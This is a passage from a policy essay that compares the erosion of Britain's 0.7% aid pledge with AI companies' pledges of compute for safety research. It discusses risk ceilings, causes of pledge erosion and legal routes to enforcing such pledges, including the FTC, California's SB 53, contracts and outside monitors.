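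The last alternative is to require a result and let companies choose how to reach it. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments can run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Unlike under a compute share, a company could get credit for using a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

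A risk of 1% a month is still very dangerous. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 42%. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%. To keep it from rising, the monthly limit would have to be lower for longer periods. A monthly limit may also conflict with a deadline. If safety research went badly, a company might be able to stay under the limit only by stopping while a foreign rival caught up. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a risk limit and a deadline.

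The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure a 1% monthly risk of something that has never happened. Engineers can estimate how often a cooling pump fails by observing thousands of them. Assessors of AI risk would rely much more on judgement, which companies would try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. The AI Futures Project also worries that companies would focus on the risk in the coming months and neglect research that takes longer.

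*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on inputs to AI research needs verified reports of how companies use their compute, because otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Risk assessors would need those reports too. Until they can measure risk well enough to enforce a limit, a modest minimum for published safety research is easier to check, and it would support some of the work needed to make those measurements possible.

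## Why do some percentage pledges erode while others last?

A minimum share for AI safety research would achieve little if companies abandoned it after a year or two. Percentage pledges erode when the payer cuts the rate, widens the definition of what counts, or doesn't pay the full amount. Suppose a ministry with a budget of £100 million has promised 10% of it to research. It can lower the rate to 7%, keep the 10% but count £3 million of office costs as research, or hand over only £7 million of the £10 million it owes. Researchers get £7 million in each case. The rate cut is the easiest to notice because the ministry usually has to announce it.

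Britain's overseas aid target has eroded in all of these ways since 2020, although the law still sets it at 0.7% of national income.

### A duty to explain

At a summit in 2005, Britain promised to work towards the United Nations target of 0.7%. According to ICAI, it doubled its aid over the next eight years, reached the target in 2013 and met it every year until 2020. All three main parties promised at the 2010 election to make the target law, and Michael Moore, a Liberal Democrat MP, introduced the bill that did so.

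The UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the responsible minister to ensure that Britain meets the target every year. If Britain misses it, the minister must give Parliament a statement explaining why and describing any steps taken to meet it the following year. The Act lists suitable explanations, including a change in national income, pressure on taxes and borrowing, and events abroad. Under Section 3, this statement is the only form of accountability, and missing the target does not make anything unlawful, so a charity or a poor country can't sue for the money.

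In 2010, a parliamentary committee warned that an almost identical draft of the bill would "provide the Government with an easy excuse for not meeting the target". Fox (2025), *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, found that nobody mentioned this warning when the Commons debated the bill. The MPs who examined the bill line by line spent five minutes on the clauses about accountability. Supporters expected embarrassment to be enough to deter future governments from missing the target.

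There was a reason to keep judges from enforcing the aid pledge: a court that ordered the government to find several billion pounds for aid would be making a decision about taxes and spending that normally belongs to elected politicians. But Parliament didn't require a vote before any planned cut either, though it could have done so without involving the courts.

In November 2020 the government announced that aid would fall to 0.5% in 2021, as a temporary response to the pandemic's damage to the public finances. Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, and Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, said at first that they would look at changing the law, but by March they had decided they didn't need to. Lord Garnier, a former solicitor general, objected that a government under a duty to hit the target "cannot deliberately aim off or fire blanks". That seems the better reading of a duty to "ensure" something,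 but section 3 made the duty very hard to enforce.

The Speaker pressed the government to give MPs a say, and in July 2021 the government put a non-binding motion to the Commons. Sunak warned that if MPs rejected it, aid would return to 0.7%, which would probably mean higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. The motion passed by 35 votes.

The British government set two conditions for restoring aid to 0.7% of national income. Official forecasts must show that the government is not borrowing for day-to-day spending and that its underlying debt is falling. The conditions lapse once aid has been at 0.7% for a year, according to HM Treasury (2021). Britain would have failed these demanding conditions when it first reached 0.7% in 2013, because it was still borrowing for day-to-day spending.

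Labour won the 2024 election on a promise to restore the 0.7% "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow", then kept the Conservatives' two tests for doing so, as Full Fact's *Is the government on track to restore development spending to 0.7%* (2026) explains. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, the prime minister, announced a further cut to 0.3% in 2027 to pay for defence. In July, ministers issued the statement that the Act requires, UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), and reported that they did not expect to meet the tests before the next election. That statement fulfilled most of the Act's requirements for a government that misses the target.

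In *Foreign Secretary statement on International Development*, Cooper defended the aid cut by calling national security "the first duty of government". This is a serious reason, and 0.2% of national income is about £6 billion a year. Defence also benefited from stronger advocates. NATO allies compare their spending every year and were pressing each other for more, whereas the people who receive British aid have no vote in Britain.

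### Asylum hotels as aid

Donor governments agreed in 1988 that some of the cost of supporting refugees during their first year in a rich country could count as aid. They reasoned that helping refugees is humanitarian work wherever it happens. The decision was controversial because the money never reaches a poor country. Britain reported none of these costs until 2010, when it reported £12 million, according to ICAI. By 2023 the figure was £4.3 billion, or 28% of all British aid.

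Most of the growth came from a rising cost per person, though more people also arrived, notably from Afghanistan and Ukraine. A backlog of asylum claims kept many of them in temporary housing for longer. At one point in 2022 the Home Office, which runs the asylum system, was renting more than 400 hotels for £6.8 million a day. Across 2022 and 2023 Britain reported spending over $25,600 per refugee or asylum seeker, compared with an average of $6,100 among donors.

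Britain had also chosen to count more refugee costs than many other countries. It includes spending on people whose asylum claims eventually fail, which Belgium doesn't, and an estimated share of what schools and the health service spend. Australia and Luxembourg count no refugee costs. Officials told ICAI that they were following mandatory reporting rules. That explanation is hard to accept because Britain reported nothing for the first 22 years, and the international body that writes the rules has advised donors to be conservative.

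Officials treated the aid target as a ceiling, so every extra pound for hotels meant a pound less for work abroad. In July 2022 the Treasury stopped all but essential aid spending for four months. It later added £2.5 billion over two years, but refugee costs in those years came to nearly £8 billion. The Home Office had little financial reason to economise, since the aid budget absorbed most of the increase. The accounting rules had the effect of putting refugee costs ahead of other aid, although ICAI found no explicit government decision to do so.

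### The latest figures

Britain spent £13.04 billion on aid in 2025, or 0.43% of national income, according to provisional figures in the foreign ministry (FCDO)'s *Statistics on International Development* (2026). Full Fact gave 0.44% in October. At 0.7%, aid would have been £21.1 billion. The plans for 2027–28 come from *UK aid spending to 2029*, in which ICAI inferred the refugee costs from departments' budgets.

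| Year | Total aid | Share of national income | Refugee costs in Britain | Share without refugee costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £15.3 billion | 0.58% | £4.3 billion | 0.42% |
| 2024 | £14.1 billion | 0.50% | £2.8 billion | 0.40% |
| 2025 | £13.0 billion | 0.43% | £2.4 billion | 0.35% |
| 2027–28 (planned) | £8.8 billion | 0.3% | £1.8 billion | 0.24% |

In 2023, counting refugee costs as aid eroded Britain's pledge more than the cut in spending did. Spending was 0.12 percentage points below the legal target, and refugee costs took up another 0.16. By 2025 the shortfall had grown to 0.27 points, while refugee costs had fallen to 0.08. Refugees still took 18.3% of Britain's aid that year, compared with a donor average of 13.2% according to the OECD (2026), the club of rich countries that collects the figures.

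Ministers no longer guarantee even the 0.3%. They have fixed aid budgets in pounds, based on the national income forecasts available at the time. In the UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), the minister Kirsty McNeill confirmed on 27 November that the result "may be above or below 0.3 per cent" in any year. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* forecasts that Britain will fall £412 million short in 2027. That is only about 0.01% of national income, but under the old system the foreign ministry would have had to make up the shortfall.

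The change also affects who benefits when refugee costs fall. Suppose the Home Office spends £300 million less on hotels than it expected. Previously, the foreign ministry would have had to spend that £300 million on other aid to reach the target, but now total aid can be £300 million lower. Bond's *How UK ODA cuts were effectively more than doubled* (2026) argues that the loss of this top-up helped to more than double the total cut in 2025, to at least £1.2 billion. Bond represents British aid charities, which lose money when aid falls, but its point about the top-up is sound.

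Fixed budgets do make it easier for aid projects to plan, even when the sum is smaller. Late in 2024 the foreign ministry had to postpone £135 million of aid until the next year at very short notice to avoid overshooting 0.5%. ICAI had long criticised such last-minute changes and welcomed their end.

A fixed sum doesn't prevent relabelling, though. Britain also promised £11.6 billion of climate aid by 2026, but it needed £2 billion of contested items to reach that total, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in *UK relied on £2bn of ‘questionable accounting’ to hit its climate-aid goal*.

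### Seven possible causes

Britain's case suggests several reasons why pledges erode, and OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge suggests others. Each reason fits at least one pledge but not all of them.

| Possible cause | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vague denominator | OpenAI never published the compute behind its 20% | Official statisticians measure Britain's national income, and aid fell anyway |
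| Fast-growing base | OpenAI's fixed amount soon became a small part of its compute | Britain's economy grew slowly while its aid shrank |
| No recipient able to demand payment | Poor countries can't sue for British aid | Nobody can sue Target for its 5%, and it still gives it |
| No independent checker | No outsider could inspect OpenAI's use of its chips | ICAI documented the erosion of British aid without stopping it |
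| Loss of a senior sponsor | OpenAI's safety team lost Ilya Sutskever's influence | Target kept its 5% long after Nelson Dayton promised it |
| Competition or fiscal crisis | Brazil moved research money into a fund for electricity bills | Britain raised aid to 0.7% while cutting most other budgets |
| Easy legal exit | British ministers need only explain a miss | Indonesia's constitution offers no exit, so the government counted school meals |

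India and Britain offer the best comparison of what happens when the law allows a percentage pledge to be missed. India's rule for its companies was at first almost the same as Britain's rule for its government. India's Parliament later made companies hand over any money they had not spent, while Britain's Parliament continued to let ministers miss the target, which they did every year from 2021.

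Governments that can't easily cut a pledge's rate tend to change what they measure instead. Indonesia widened the definition of education, and California took sales tax out of the base for its schools' guarantee. Governments can also pay less than a strong law requires, as in the Philippines, where local governments received far less than their legal share of taxes.

The power to demand payment helps most when it belongs to the people who would receive the money. American health insurers owe refunds directly to their customers, and Indonesian teachers went to court repeatedly over the education budget. But the people who pay can also sue, as some electricity customers in Seattle did to try to stop the city from spending their money on art.

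Independent checks have had mixed results. Portland's auditors found much the same gaps in 2011 as in 2005, while San Francisco, where a commission sees each art budget, kept complete records. Checking seems to work better as a routine step before the money is spent than as an occasional report afterwards.

The loss of a sponsor is the hardest cause to test, because sponsors often leave when other things are going wrong. Britain abolished its separate aid department in 2020, the same year that the pandemic struck and the government announced the first cut. Hill's *Little Britain or Great Britain?* (2026) traces the decline to the turmoil after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union and attributes the cuts to both main parties. Devex's *Beyond aid cuts* points to the weak standing of the minister who later held the aid brief, the first from the unelected House of Lords since 2003. Yet prominent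 supporters did not save the target. The 2021 motion passed even though Theresa May, a former prime minister from the governing party, opposed it.

A crisis mostly explains when a pledge comes under attack, not which pledges survive. Denmark and Norway first met the 0.7% target in the 1970s and were still meeting it in 2016, according to ICAI's *Management of the 0.7% ODA spending target*, and Luxembourg had met it since 2000. All three had been through the 2008 financial crisis. Pledges can also shrink without a crisis. After India introduced its 2% law, its most generous companies cut their giving towards that level, apparently because generosity no longer set them apart.

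Small pledges may also last longer because cutting them saves little. Percent-for-art laws have lasted for decades, and some cities have raised their rates, but scrapping a pledge of 2% of a library's construction cost would do little for a city's budget. Britain's aid target was large enough that cutting it could fund a big increase in defence spending. Indonesia's 20% for education is a strong counterexample, since it is far larger relative to the budget and has survived, at least on paper, since 2002.

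Britain's pledge eroded mainly because governments had an easy way out of it and defence spending competed for the money. Neither reason would probably have been enough alone, because governments had the same way out from 2015 to 2020 and didn't use it. These pledges are well documented, but a company that quietly drops a pledge leaves little evidence of why.

### What could bind an AI company

Suppose an AI company uses the equivalent of 1 billion H100 chip-hours a year and announces on its website that 10% will go to safety research, but delivers 4%. The shortfall is 60 million chip-hours, worth about $120 million at $2 an hour. No American regulator or court is known to have enforced a promise of this kind, so the nearest precedents involve other kinds of promises.

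The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. A promised safety share would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that customers cared about it when they chose the product. The promise would be easier to enforce if it appeared in a sales brochure for hospitals than in a blog post for researchers. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

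California also has false advertising laws. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech under these laws. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false. The case is a useful precedent because it concerned the company's conduct rather than the quality of its shoes. But California voters narrowed the law in 2004, and private individuals can now sue only if they have lost money or property, which a ChatGPT subscriber would struggle to show over a missing safety experiment.

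Investors who sue over a false statement under the general anti-fraud rule of securities law must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But a company can be liable for an important false statement in the documents it files before first selling shares to the public, even if it made an honest mistake. Anthropic has filed such a document, so any compute figures in it carry more legal risk than figures in a blog post.

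A report about the past is much easier to enforce than a promise about the future. "We used 10% last year" is either true or false, while "We will use 10%" is false only if the company never meant it. Listed companies also have extra protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Judges tend to dismiss vague statements of good intentions, as a federal appeals court did in 2017 when shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard over its ethics code, but an exact percentage is harder to dismiss. The market regulator has already punished false claims about AI, and in 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of it.

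Shareholders may have little reason to enforce a safety pledge, however. If the company saved $120 million by breaking its promise, its profit may have risen. Investors can recover money only if the share price falls when the breach is revealed, which might happen after an accident or a scandal but not necessarily before.

SB 53, California's AI transparency law, comes closest to covering pledges of compute for safety. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks and how the developer manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law doesn't require developers to devote any share of compute to safety, but if a developer pledged 10% in its framework and didn't deliver it, the state's attorney general could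 seek a fine.

The fine is at most $1 million per violation, less than 1% of what the company in the example saved. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This closely resembles the British aid law, which also requires an explanation.

A contract could be much stronger. Suppose the company signs an agreement to supply a university with 100 million chip-hours a year, in quarterly instalments. If it delivers only 40 million, the university can sue, and a court could base the damages on the cost of renting the missing chip-hours elsewhere, about $120 million. An internal safety team can't sue, because it is part of the company that made the promise. The contract would have to give the university access to the figures and, if it promised a share instead of an amount, define the base. It should also restrict early termination,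 or the company could cancel once the chips became valuable for something else. AI companies have given outside researchers grants and free use of their models, but none is known to have given an outsider an enforceable right to a share of its compute.

Outside monitors can make a broken promise embarrassing, though they can't compel payment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Some of the companies cited what their competitors might do. These cases are the best recent evidence of how AI companies treat voluntary safety promises under competition, although the promises were not spending pledges.

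None of the 37 indicators measures the share of compute spent on safety, and the reviewers could not have verified that share from public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. The institute also campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, so companies can dismiss its grades as advocacy. Max Tegmark, its chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number that take part. But a company may answer a survey to look responsible without moving any compute to safety research.

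A monitor with access to the company's chip records could establish that 60 million hours were missing. If the university's contract made that finding binding, the company would have to supply the hours or pay for them.
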